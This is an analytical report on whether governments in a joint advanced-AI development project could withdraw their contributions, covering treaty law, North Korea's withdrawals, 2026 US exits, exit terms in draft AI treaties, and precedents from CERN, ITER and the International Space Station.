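# Whether states can build advanced AI jointly without keeping the option to withdraw

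## What a joint AI project would share, and how a member could take it back

A joint AI project is an organisation in which several governments fund, oversee and share the development of advanced AI. No such project has yet built a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Companies build those models, and nearly all of the companies are American or Chinese. Since at least 2023, researchers have drawn up plans for governments to do the work together. Some plans aim to stop a race between countries, others to keep one country from holding the technology alone, and others to secure a supply of AI that neither the United States nor China can cut off.

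All of these plans assume that members will leave their contributions in place. But governments sometimes quit treaties and bring troops home early, and a government that has lent chips and scientists to a joint laboratory may later want them back. The damage would depend on what the member contributed, where those contributions are located, and what the other members were counting on.

### What goes in and what comes out

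The scarcest input is compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, while the other six members of the G7 together had the equivalent of 79,000.

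Most of the money goes to compute. A single leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025, and Abecassis and colleagues project that one will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, with another $20.6 billion for the cluster of chips it runs on. They extend past growth (2.4 times a year for runs, 1.9 times for clusters) and repeat a warning from the research group Epoch AI that the underlying figures have significant limitations. Other forecasts were much higher. The head of Anthropic expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, compared with $1.15 billion in this projection. The case for pooling is the same under any of these forecasts. Training a model costs the same whether it serves one country or ten, so the other members pay less when a country joins and more when one leaves.

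Staff appear less concentrated than chips. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count is generous because it includes people who left a third country for California decades ago. Abecassis and colleagues describe governments that would "call home" such researchers. Data is the easiest input to find, because most of it is on the public internet. The expensive part is the labelling and annotation, which companies pay experts to do and then keep private.

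The last input is algorithmic know-how: which designs work at scale, which data mixtures to use, and which promising ideas failed and why. Leading laboratories protect it as trade secrets and seldom patent it, because a patent would reveal the method.

A joint AI project would first produce a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. The weights in turn provide access (who may use the model, and for what) and revenue, if the project sells that access. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding members to decide whether to license the model, run it centrally for all members or release it openly. That choice matters a good deal for what a departing member can take with it.

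### Three designs for a joint project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), the oldest and most ambitious of the three plans, proposed one worldwide institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a set size (the paper suggested 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations) and make cloud companies enforce the ban. A single, highly secure facility would do the permitted research, slowly, and all members would share the benefits. Members would withhold AI chips from outsiders and from any member that broke the rules. The paper set aside whether states would agree to any of this. Nothing like MAGIC exists three years later, but it is still the clearest example of a project whose purpose fails if one capable member leaves.

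Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of notes from a research group, sets out a plan with far less sharing of power. Forethought describes the series as work in progress that it does not plan to pursue. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically valuable mental work. The United States would lead a coalition to build it and make the day-to-day decisions, while the other members would have real influence over only a few. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* attributes most of the gain to two effects: the project would have a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in fact, and it would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The template is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat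 is also a warning. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* records that it became a private company in 2001, after rival networks had appeared and the Cold War motive for American support had gone.

The third plan, a blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, excludes the United States and China. Its members would be middle powers, states with real AI resources but too few to match either country alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reaches the same judgement about those resources. Members would build a few core facilities and link other data centres across borders. Each would contribute money, chips, data or people, and would receive licences and access in proportion. The partnership would hold no monopoly and would compete with American and Chinese developers, while buying its chips largely from American companies. The United States could therefore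 cut off most of the partnership's chip supply without being a member.

Neither MAGIC nor the blueprint includes terms for a member state that leaves. The omission is odd in MAGIC, which is based on a treaty and has detailed rules for scientists who leave.

### What governments had set up by late 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the nearest thing to a joint AI project among governments was the three-day-old European Future AI Initiative. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). It will be a non-profit laboratory committed to open science. It starts with more than €1 billion, of which private partners such as Schwarz Digits and the chip company AMD have pledged €800 million over five years. The governments are "planning" to provide 100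 million chip-hours a year on public computers for five years. The legal body that will run the laboratory still needs approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start.

A hundred million chip-hours a year is the output of about 11,400 chips running continuously, a little under half the number in the German supercomputer Jupiter. The cash would pay for roughly one leading training run at the price the blueprint projects for 2026. That could fund serious research into new methods, which is the laboratory's declared aim, but it would not keep pace with the largest companies. For durability, the form of the public contribution matters more than these amounts. The seven governments have promised time on machines, which they can stop granting more easily than they can recover cash already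 spent.

Most other intergovernmental activity in 2026 fell short of joint development, and some of it consisted of declarations. In September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. In October, *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research* (Daws, 2026) covered the Kyoto Vision, a common agenda for AI in government science endorsed by seventeen countries. France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden set up an AI defence centre in November, but its tasks are to share best practices, anticipate advances and develop practical solutions, according to *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The main US initiative was Pax Silica,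 a consortium whose members coordinate on the supply chain for chips and AI but do not train a model together. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) described its growth in June.

Shared data centres come closer, because a joint project could use them later. In July the European Union invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large sites for training AI. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, described a €30 billion plan with about €1 billion committed and American chips throughout. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* put the public funding on offer at just under €10 billion, so the two reports probably count different funds. The schedule has slipped, since the blueprint assumed five such sites, with more than 100,000 chips each, by 2027. A smaller joint machine, the LUMI AI supercomputer, should start running that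 year at a cost of €387.8 million (Rißka, *LUMI AI Factory*). Nineteen EU states have also launched an industrial programme worth over €10 billion (Krempl 2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*), but it aims to build a European AI industry, not one shared model.

### Five ways to take a share back

Suppose a group of middle powers builds a joint project, and one member supplies fifty researchers and a tenth of the chips. If the project held all the AI compute that the G7 countries other than the United States had in October 2025, that tenth would be about 8,000 H100s.

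*Withdrawal* is the formal end of membership. The member sends a letter and, after a notice period, loses its seat and votes. It doesn't have to remove anything from the project, since it could lease its chips to the project afterwards and its fifty researchers could stay on as employees.

In a *recall*, a government takes back the people, money or equipment it contributed, which it can do while remaining a member. For example, it could fly its fifty people home in March and switch its 8,000 chips to national work while its ambassador keeps attending board meetings. This is worse for engineers in the middle of a training run than a withdrawal letter that takes effect in a year.

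A *caveat* is a restriction on how a contribution may be used. A government might leave its chips and researchers in the project but forbid the project to use the chips for any model with military uses, or tell the researchers to stay away from cyber-security work. On paper, the government still contributes its full tenth, but the project can do less with it. If several members attach different caveats, there may be little work left for which the project can use all of its chips.

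Only a host state, one with joint facilities on its territory, can carry out a *seizure*. Suppose the member also hosts the main data centre, which holds half of everyone's chips and a copy of the weights, and its police close the site. The others would lose half of their compute, rather than the tenth they would lose in a recall, and a single government would hold a model that all of them paid for.

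A state *defects* when it abandons or breaks a commitment to the other members, whether or not it formally leaves. For example, a member might copy the project's training methods into a secret national laboratory while still attending every meeting. Withdrawal is not defection if the state respects the notice period and every duty of secrecy that outlasts membership, even if the other members resent it.

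### The right, the power and the will to leave

There are three separate questions about whether a member could leave a joint project: does the state have a legal right to leave, does it have the physical and technical power to take its share with it, and would it want to leave? Arguments about joint projects often treat these as one question.

A member's legal right to withdraw what it contributed does not always match its practical ability to do so. If the member's 8,000 chips are in a neighbour's data centre, a treaty may entitle it to remove them, but the neighbour's customs officers could still detain the lorries. If the chips are in its own capital and the treaty allows no exit, it could remove them within hours despite having no right to. A government can reassign its civil servants, but a scientist with a private contract and a family near the laboratory may decline to come home.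 Even a member with both the right and the ability to withdraw may stay for decades because its hospitals run on the project's model and it has no substitute.

The familiar objection that sovereign states can always leave is incomplete, because it is mostly about law, which does little to determine who holds a working copy of the weights. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they treat a remedy for one part of the problem as if it settled a member's right, power and will to withdraw. An exit clause, the treaty article that sets out who may leave and on what terms, deals with the right. Key splitting limits the power by dividing a decryption key so that only a set number of holders together can use it. Licences in proportion to contributions affect the will. The will can change fastest, because one election can replace the government that wanted to join, while treaties take years to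 amend and data centres take years to build.

The blueprint shows that a design choice can make states more willing to join while leaving them able to withdraw. Abecassis and colleagues point to French and British work on federated learning, in which national computing centres contribute to one training process and each keeps full control of its own machines and data. That should make it much easier for a cautious government to join, but it also lets the government pull its machines and data out later. Abecassis and colleagues favour concentrating the chips in a few core facilities, for performance and to gather a critical mass of talent. Most members could then no longer cut off any of the project's computing power, while the hosts could cut off much more of it.

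### What can go back, and what the others lose

The contributions differ in whether anyone can return them at all.

| Contribution | What a departing member can take | What the others keep |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on its own soil | All of them, at once | Nothing |
| Chips in another member's data centre | Whatever the host lets it ship | The use of the chips until then |
| Money | Payments not yet made | Whatever the money has already bought |
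| Researchers | Those willing to go | Their code, notes and trained colleagues |
| Data | Its own originals and future supplies | Existing copies, and models already trained on them |
| Know-how | A full copy, in people's heads | A full copy |
| Model weights | A full copy, if it ever held one | A full copy |

Unlike chips, know-how and model weights can be in several places at once, so a member that leaves with them deprives the others only of exclusive possession. The member also cannot give them back. It can hand over a disk, but proving that no other copy exists is nearly impossible, and its researchers cannot unlearn what they know. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC's scientists sign secrecy agreements under threat of prison and promise not to do similar work elsewhere after they leave. Such rules may well restrain a scientist who is tempted by a company's offer, but they look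 weak when her own government has called her home to do that work, because its courts would have to punish her.

The remaining members first lose resources, though this loss is often smaller than it sounds. If the project loses a tenth of its chips and spreads the work evenly over the rest, a 90-day training run takes 100 days. The fifty researchers could be harder to replace. Abecassis and colleagues think that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite its compute and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers.

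Loss of secrecy is more serious, and buying more chips cannot repair it. One precaution is to give each member less to take if it leaves. Intelsat shared all of its technical information, but a contributor to the discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests that an AI version could share only some and split the weights into encrypted pieces among the founders.

The same contributor relays the argument that countries inside a joint project no longer have a reason to build frontier AI of their own. A country that leaves has that reason again, and it takes trained staff with it. The others must then guess how fast it is moving, and they may drop their own precautions to stay ahead. This would be the most serious loss under MAGIC or the Forethought plan, because both depend on there being no second developer. The blueprint's partnership would lose less, since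 it expects to compete with American and Chinese developers from the start. The new European laboratory has little to fear on either count, because it plans to work in the open and has no monopoly for a departing member to break. France or Poland could, however, take computing time from it.

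## The legal right to leave a treaty

A state's right to leave a joint AI project would depend first on the treaty that created it. If that treaty did not address withdrawal, the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) would apply. By default, states remain bound, and under Article 42 a party may withdraw only on terms found in its own treaty or in the Convention. International lawyers generally regard these rules as customary law, which also binds states that never joined the Convention.

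### What the general rules allow

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers the ordinary cases, in which a state leaves in the way the treaty sets out, or at any time with the consent of all the parties. The state can revoke its notice of withdrawal until it takes effect. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state must leave the whole treaty, so a member of a joint AI project could not drop its duty to supply chips while keeping its licence to the model.

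Article 56 covers treaties that have no terms for ending or leaving them. A state may not leave such a treaty unless the parties can be shown to have intended to allow exit, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In either case, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

A joint AI treaty without an exit clause would probably fall under the second exception. Humphrey Waldock, who drafted an early version of the rule for the UN in 1963, gave examples of treaties that a state could leave. According to the United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997), they included alliances and treaties for technical cooperation, and a joint AI project resembles both. But the final text of Article 56 has no such list, so other members could dispute a state's right to leave.

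Three further articles let states end or suspend a treaty when something has gone wrong. Article 60 covers a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If a host state seized the project's main data centre, the other members could end the treaty by unanimous agreement, either with the host alone or for everyone. A member acting alone could only suspend the treaty. It could suspend the treaty towards the host if the breach specially affected that member, or suspend all of its own obligations if the breach had radically changed every party's position. A member's secret rival laboratory might well meet that last test, because each member's restraint depends on the others'.

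Article 61 applies when something indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared. A fire in the project's only data centre would probably justify a suspension at most, since the members could build another.

Article 62, on changed circumstances, looks more promising to a government that wants to leave, but its conditions are strict. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis for joining, the change must radically transform what the state still has to do, and the parties must not have foreseen the change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a likely candidate is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. But anyone negotiating an AI treaty today foresees that possibility. A state also cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach.

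These ways out are also slow. The state must notify the other parties of its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must seek a settlement, and after twelve months either side can request conciliation. Appointing five conciliators can take four months, and their report, which is not binding, can take another twelve. If every step took its full time, the process would last about two and a half years, during which a joint project could train and replace several models.

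Once a withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 releases the state from further performance but leaves intact any rights and obligations the treaty has already created. The state would still owe an overdue contribution. It is less clear whether it must still keep the project's secrets, because doing so after withdrawal looks like further performance. The drafters of a joint AI treaty would be wise to state that the duty of secrecy continues after a state leaves, which Article 70 allows.

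### Unlimited duration and supreme interests

A treaty's members may be free to leave it even if it is of unlimited duration. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, had no end date, and the United States left it in 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 also had no end date, and the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

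The usual way out of an arms treaty is a supreme-interests clause. In the standard wording, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject of the treaty, have jeopardised its supreme interests. The important words are "if it decides". The state has to give notice and normally has to describe the events, but the clause appoints nobody to judge whether they were extraordinary enough. (The 1962 Nassau Agreement used similar words to let Britain take back missiles it had assigned to NATO.)

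The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice of withdrawal, the 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons required six, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve. Unusually, under the last treaty, a state that is party to an armed conflict when its notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. A joint AI project could similarly delay any exit until the current training run has finished, although no draft discussed here does so.

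States have rarely used these withdrawal clauses. In Finke's survey, no party had invoked the clause in the Biological Weapons Convention or the Prohibition Treaty. North Korea is the only state to have invoked the clause in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and it did so twice.

### North Korea and the treaty without an exit

North Korea tested whether governments can make a treaty legally permanent on 23 August 1997, when its foreign minister wrote to the UN that his country was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. According to Evatt, in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, this was the first such notice since the Covenant took effect in 1976. The letter blamed a critical resolution that a UN human rights sub-commission had adopted two days earlier, and asserted that no international rule or procedure could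 restrict the right to withdraw.

The Covenant has no exit clause, so UN lawyers checked whether the Vienna rules allowed North Korea to leave. They concluded that the omission was deliberate, because the same negotiators had put an exit clause in the Covenant's Optional Protocol, and a convention on racial discrimination adopted a year earlier had one too. They also argued that human rights treaties, by their nature, express universal values from which states should not retreat. They found no changed circumstances, since the sub-commission was not one of the Covenant's own bodies. The remaining rule was Article 54, so the United Nations told North Korea that it could leave only if every other party agreed.

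The Human Rights Committee, which supervises the Covenant, reached the same conclusion in *General Comment No. 26 (61)* in October 1997. Its additional reason was that the rights belong to the people living in a country, who keep them whatever a later government does. North Korea repeated its position in November, but this did not change the legal conclusion.

States can make a treaty permanent, or very nearly, by forbidding withdrawal or by making it clear that they left out an exit clause on purpose. The Committee's added reason would not apply to AI, because access to another country's chips is not a human right, but explicit wording would make a treaty permanent without it. It is less clear what permanence achieved in practice. North Korea denied in its letter that it had any human rights problems, and a ruling that it remained a party gave the Committee no means to make it comply.

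The NPT, by contrast, did include a right to leave, and the dispute was over how North Korea (the DPRK) used it. Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests (Finke mistakenly gives six months). North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In a letter about leaving the International Atomic Energy Agency, it claimed a "unique status" because its withdrawal from the NPT was only suspended (DPRK 1994). In January 2003 it declared that it was leaving the treaty with immediate effect, on the grounds that only one day of the original notice remained.

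The argument that North Korea had only paused its 1993 notice is weak, because the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice but has no provision for pausing one. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give another three months' notice in 2003. Those three months had passed by the summer, so the objection then had little practical value. Many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

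The legal answer did not determine what the state did in either case. A member that kept its chips at home could likewise leave a joint AI treaty whether or not it had the legal right. The law would still affect how other governments respond, since sanctions are easier to justify against a state that broke a treaty than against one that left legally.

### How often states leave

Exit clauses are normal in treaties. All the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey have one, and the UN's lawyers said that even among human rights treaties, the Covenant was in a "relative minority" without one. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau compared notice periods in 86 international agreements. Finke uses their figures to place four months at the 28th percentile, so most of the agreements require longer notice.

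States rarely leave international organisations. The best count is in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), which covers 534 formal organisations, each with a treaty, a secretariat and at least three members. It found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries, with no recent increase. The count relies mainly on news archives, supplemented by organisations' own records, so it could miss little-reported exits from obscure bodies, but it is unlikely to miss many important ones.

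Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members or when their relative power was declining. A declining state has reason to bargain before its position gets worse. Populist and nationalist governments were not systematically more likely to leave. States also did not leave more often when an organisation had strong enforcement powers, which is mildly good news for a demanding AI project, although governments that dislike enforcement may never have joined such organisations.

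About half of the states that leave an organisation later return, but this finding needs care when applied to AI. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s and rejoined in 2003, then left again in 2018 and rejoined in 2023. An AI project that needed a departed member's chips for this year's model could not wait twenty years for it to return, as UNESCO did.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. They see exit mainly as a bargaining tool, and a threat can work even if it is never carried out. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. An organisation that keeps all its members may therefore still have made concessions to the one it most feared losing.

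### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it.

The total of 66 makes the change look larger than it was, because many of the bodies are not organisations that a state can legally leave. One is a department of the UN secretariat. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits, which in this report's terms is closer to recall. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on the list. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026) cites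 an estimate that the 66 bodies accounted for less than 3% of what the country gave to international organisations in 2023.

The order also did not end any treaty membership by itself. The Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research, one of the 66, responded the next day by quoting the article of its founding agreement that requires six months' written notice through diplomatic channels (IAI, 2026). The table shows the status of some of the better-known exits as of 5 December 2026, including two that were not on the January list.

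| Body or treaty | Among the 66? | US notice | Exit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice Commission (constitutional law) | Yes | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| International Tropical Timber Agreement | Yes | 23 July 2026 | 21 October 2026 |
| UN climate convention | Yes | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |
| Paris Agreement on climate | No | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| UNESCO | No | 2025 | 31 December 2026 |

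The climate dates come from two United Nations notices, both titled *United States of America* (2025 and 2026), and the timber dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006*. The United States is therefore still a party to the climate convention eleven months after the order to leave it. In September it gave notice that it was leaving a European anti-corruption body that was not on the list, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026), which also reported the Venice Commission exit.

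US law could in principle slow a president who wants to leave a treaty, but the Constitution has no rule on leaving international bodies. The Senate approved the climate convention by a two-thirds majority, and the International Bar Association's *US presidency* quotes a lawyer who finds it "very interesting" whether a presidential memorandum is enough to undo that approval. Partners who counted on a Senate vote to keep the United States in a joint AI project would be relying on an unsettled point of law.

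### Should a joint project have an exit clause?

The main argument for an exit clause is that it encourages states to join. Laurence Helfer, a scholar of international law, is closely associated with this view, and Finke refers to Koremenos and Nau for a full treatment of exit terms as an incentive to join. Suppose a government believes a joint project has an 80% chance of going well and being worth €10 billion to it, and a 20% chance of going badly and costing it €50 billion. If it can never leave, it expects to lose €2 billion (8 minus 10), so it stays out. If it could leave early enough to limit its loss in the bad outcome to €10 billion, it would expect to gain €6 billion (8 minus 2), so it would join.

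By the same reasoning, a state that can leave a treaty can promise more, such as accepting intrusive inspections or handing over more of its chips, because it won't be stuck if the terms turn out badly. The NPT is consistent with this, since its members accepted unprecedented inspections and had a right to leave. But Finke attributes the inspections to how much governments feared nuclear war, and one treaty isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

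Finke adds that a state with too little freedom under a treaty is more likely to violate it. I find this the most persuasive point for a joint AI project, because a hidden violation is worse for the other members than an open exit. When a member gives notice, the others at least know to revoke its access.

The objection is that the withdrawal clause protects the newcomer by exposing the other members to more risk. They size data centres around its chips and share secrets with its staff, but its commitment to them is weaker if it can leave easily. They should accept the clause only if they would gain more from the newcomer staying than they would lose from its leaving. The clause also favours powerful members. The Postal Union gave way to the United States' threat to leave because the country would have been hard to replace. A small member making the same threat would have had far less bargaining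 power.

Small members have their own reason to want a right to leave, which is protection against the largest member. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone, while the other eight founders would share 15%. All members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. A small member that came to fear domination would have neither a controlling vote nor its own frontier model, and leaving would be its last legal way to get such a model.

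A government that believed the next training run was dangerous, and had lost the vote on it, would also want at least the right to stop contributing. But leaving would not stop the run unless the project needed that government's chips or staff, and it would remove a cautious member from the board. A right to halt the run would protect such a government better. Forethought proposes giving every founding government this right through kill switches at the data centres.

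### Exit terms in draft AI treaties

The draft treaties with the most careful exit terms are ones that would limit AI. One accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Article XV of the draft gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets any party withdraw with twelve months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in jeopardy.

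During those twelve months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI. It must place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under approved control or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still take "Protective Actions" against it if there is credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence.

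This closes the gap that North Korea used, at least on paper. But a state would face its heaviest obligation when it is least willing to comply, since a government that leaves because it wants superintelligence would have to surrender its chips first. Only the threat of protective action backs the duty. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty also creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, so the remaining parties would have to argue that the departed state had consented to the duty when it joined.

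Finke also proposes limiting AI, through an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap the computing power used for training. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when the members could safely relax the cap. Any member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. If an outside country started building a data centre large enough to catch up, the members would need time to respond. Finke chose four months because the fastest such construction so far took about that long.

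A state that had to give a year's notice could lose its lead in that race before it was free to act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), another draft that would halt AI development, estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

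Under Forethought's draft treaty, states would build AI jointly, and its published text has no withdrawal article. CERN, the ITER fusion project and the International Space Station also pool money and equipment, but all three have written exit terms.

The draft has no withdrawal clause, and the legal effect of that omission is uncertain. The treaty is meant to be an interim arrangement, replaced within five years of the creation of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. A member could argue that a temporary scheme for technical cooperation implies a right to leave on twelve months' notice. The others could answer that the treaty does provide for its own ending, so Article 56 does not apply and everyone must stay until the replacement. The question would matter most after an amendment. The draft allows amendments by two-thirds of the votes, and the United States and the other founders together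 would hold 67%. A country that joined later could therefore be bound by terms it had voted against, with no clause allowing it to withdraw.

A member that left would keep some benefits. Countries outside the project that refrain from training frontier models would still receive a share of the profits, the right to buy access to some models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. One that resumed frontier training would lose all AI-related trade with the members. Forethought wrote these terms for countries that never joined, but they would also determine what a member would lose by leaving.

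## Exit clauses in shared science and technology projects

Governments have pooled money, equipment and staff in large technical projects since the 1950s, and the founding agreements show how far they were willing to commit themselves. Three of the best-known projects are still running: CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France; and the International Space Station. At least some members of each may leave, though on quite different terms. The agreement to build the supersonic airliner Concorde had no exit terms, and British ministers spent most of ten years looking for a way out.

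### What the founding texts allow

The terms below come from CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), JAXA's *Article 28 Withdrawal* (1998) for the space station, and Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty* (1962).

| Project | Who may leave | After how long | Notice | What the leaver still owes | What it keeps |
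|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Any member | Seven years from the Convention's start, plus any minimum term for a programme | 12 to 24 months | Dues until it leaves, and arguably a share of pension and health costs | The published results, but no claim on CERN's assets |
| ITER | Any party except the host | Ten years from the agreement's start | 12 to 24 months | Its full construction share, plus decommissioning if it leaves during operation | Rights it acquired before leaving |
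| Space station | Any partner state | At any time | At least 12 months | Duties on liability and data; Canada must leave its equipment usable | Its own modules, unless an exit deal transfers them |
| Concorde | Neither state without the other's consent | No terms | No terms | No terms, but British lawyers expected damages | No terms |

A state can give notice of withdrawal from CERN only after seven years and from ITER only after ten, counted from the day the agreement took effect rather than the day the state joined. CERN's period ended in September 1961 and ITER's in October 2017, so a state that joined either project now could give notice almost at once. Membership ends at the close of the financial year after the one in which the state gives notice. CERN's financial year is the calendar year, so a member that gave notice on 31 December 2026 would leave at the end of 2027, while one that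 gave notice a day later would have to stay until the end of 2028.

Article 26 of the ITER agreement allows any party "other than the Host Party" to withdraw. The Host Party is Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community. France, where the reactor stands, is not itself a party. Euratom is committed for the agreement's full 35 years, until October 2042, unless all the parties agree to end it sooner. The rule makes sense for any project with one irreplaceable site, though it would not stop a host from closing that site. CERN's Convention has no such rule for its hosts, Switzerland and France.

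A party that leaves ITER still owes its whole share of the construction cost, but it owes a share of the decommissioning cost only if it leaves while the reactor is operating. The reactor is unfinished, so a member that left today would owe nothing for decommissioning, which gives a doubtful member a reason to leave before operation starts. Much of the construction share consists of components that members make at home, so a state would have to keep making parts after leaving. No court could force it to do so without its consent, because under the ITER agreement disputes go beyond consultation and mediation only if the parties agree. CERN's members, by contrast, agreed in advance that the International Court of Justice would hear disputes they could not settle another way.

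CERN's Convention lists no exit charge, but a state that leaves might still owe a large sum. CERN runs its own pension and health insurance schemes, and member states' contributions have to cover their liabilities. The CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners in case of withdrawal* puts these at about 7 billion Swiss francs for pensions and 3 billion for health insurance. *The obligations of CERN Member States in the event of withdrawal* (2012), by CERN's management, addresses what a departing state would owe. If a state that pays 2% of the budget had to cover 2% of those liabilities, it would owe about 200 million francs. The Convention has no formula for this, so the actual amount would have to be negotiated.

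A joint AI project could borrow CERN's rule for members that sign up to individual programmes, such as a new accelerator. For each programme, two-thirds of the members can set a minimum period of participation and a spending ceiling for that period. Once these are set, any participating state can veto a change to either. A government therefore commits to one machine at a known maximum price. The same rule would work for one data centre or one series of training runs.

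The International Space Station has the loosest exit terms. The *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* (1998) lets any of its parties (Canada, members of the European Space Agency, Japan, Russia and the United States) leave on a year's notice. If one European country leaves, Europe's joint obligations stay the same and the remaining European parties must cover its share. If Canada, which supplied the robotic arm, leaves, it must give the United States the hardware, drawings, software and spares needed to keep the Canadian equipment working, and the United States must pay adequate compensation for any equipment it takes over. The agreement sets no matching duty for Russia, although the station relies on Russian engines to hold its orbit.

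A partner that withdraws also remains bound by the station agreement's articles on liability and on the exchange of data and goods, so it must keep protecting confidential technical data.

### When members left, or said they would

Two members have left CERN, both over money. Yugoslavia, a founder, announced its departure in 1961, the year the seven-year bar on withdrawal ended. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. CERN lost little besides their subscriptions, since it kept the accelerators and Spanish physicists could still read the published results. Rejoining also costs money, because CERN's Convention requires a state that joins late to contribute to capital spending the others have already made.

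Austria nearly became the third state to leave CERN. In May 2009 its science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would withdraw at the end of 2010 to free money for other research. Scientists protested, and Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled him within two weeks. Even if Hahn had sent a formal letter, the notice period would have given Austria more than eighteen months to settle the matter.

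The United States had left ITER by 1999, while the project was still a design, after Congress cut off funding in 1998. The European Union, Japan and Russia finished a smaller and cheaper design in 2001, and the United States came back in 2003, in time to help negotiate the present agreement. The agreement bars members from withdrawing for its first ten years, but this did not guarantee American funding. In December 2007, two months after it took effect, Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million that the administration had requested for ITER. The United States stayed a member, as the agreement required, but mostly did not pay that year.

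CERN has remedies for non-payment that ITER lacks. A CERN member loses its vote once its arrears exceed its dues for the current year and the year before, and two-thirds of the members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations. Neither threat would put much pressure on a member that supplied something the project could not replace.

Russia threatened to leave the International Space Station but stayed. In July 2022, five months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Yuri Borisov, the new head of Russia's space agency, told President Putin that Russia had decided to leave after 2024. NASA said it had received no formal notice, so the one-year notice period under Article 28 never began. In April 2023 NASA announced that Russia had confirmed its support for the station until 2028. The Russian modules draw some of their power from the American side, and the American side needs Russian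 propulsion. This mutual dependence probably mattered more to Russia's staying than anything in Article 28.

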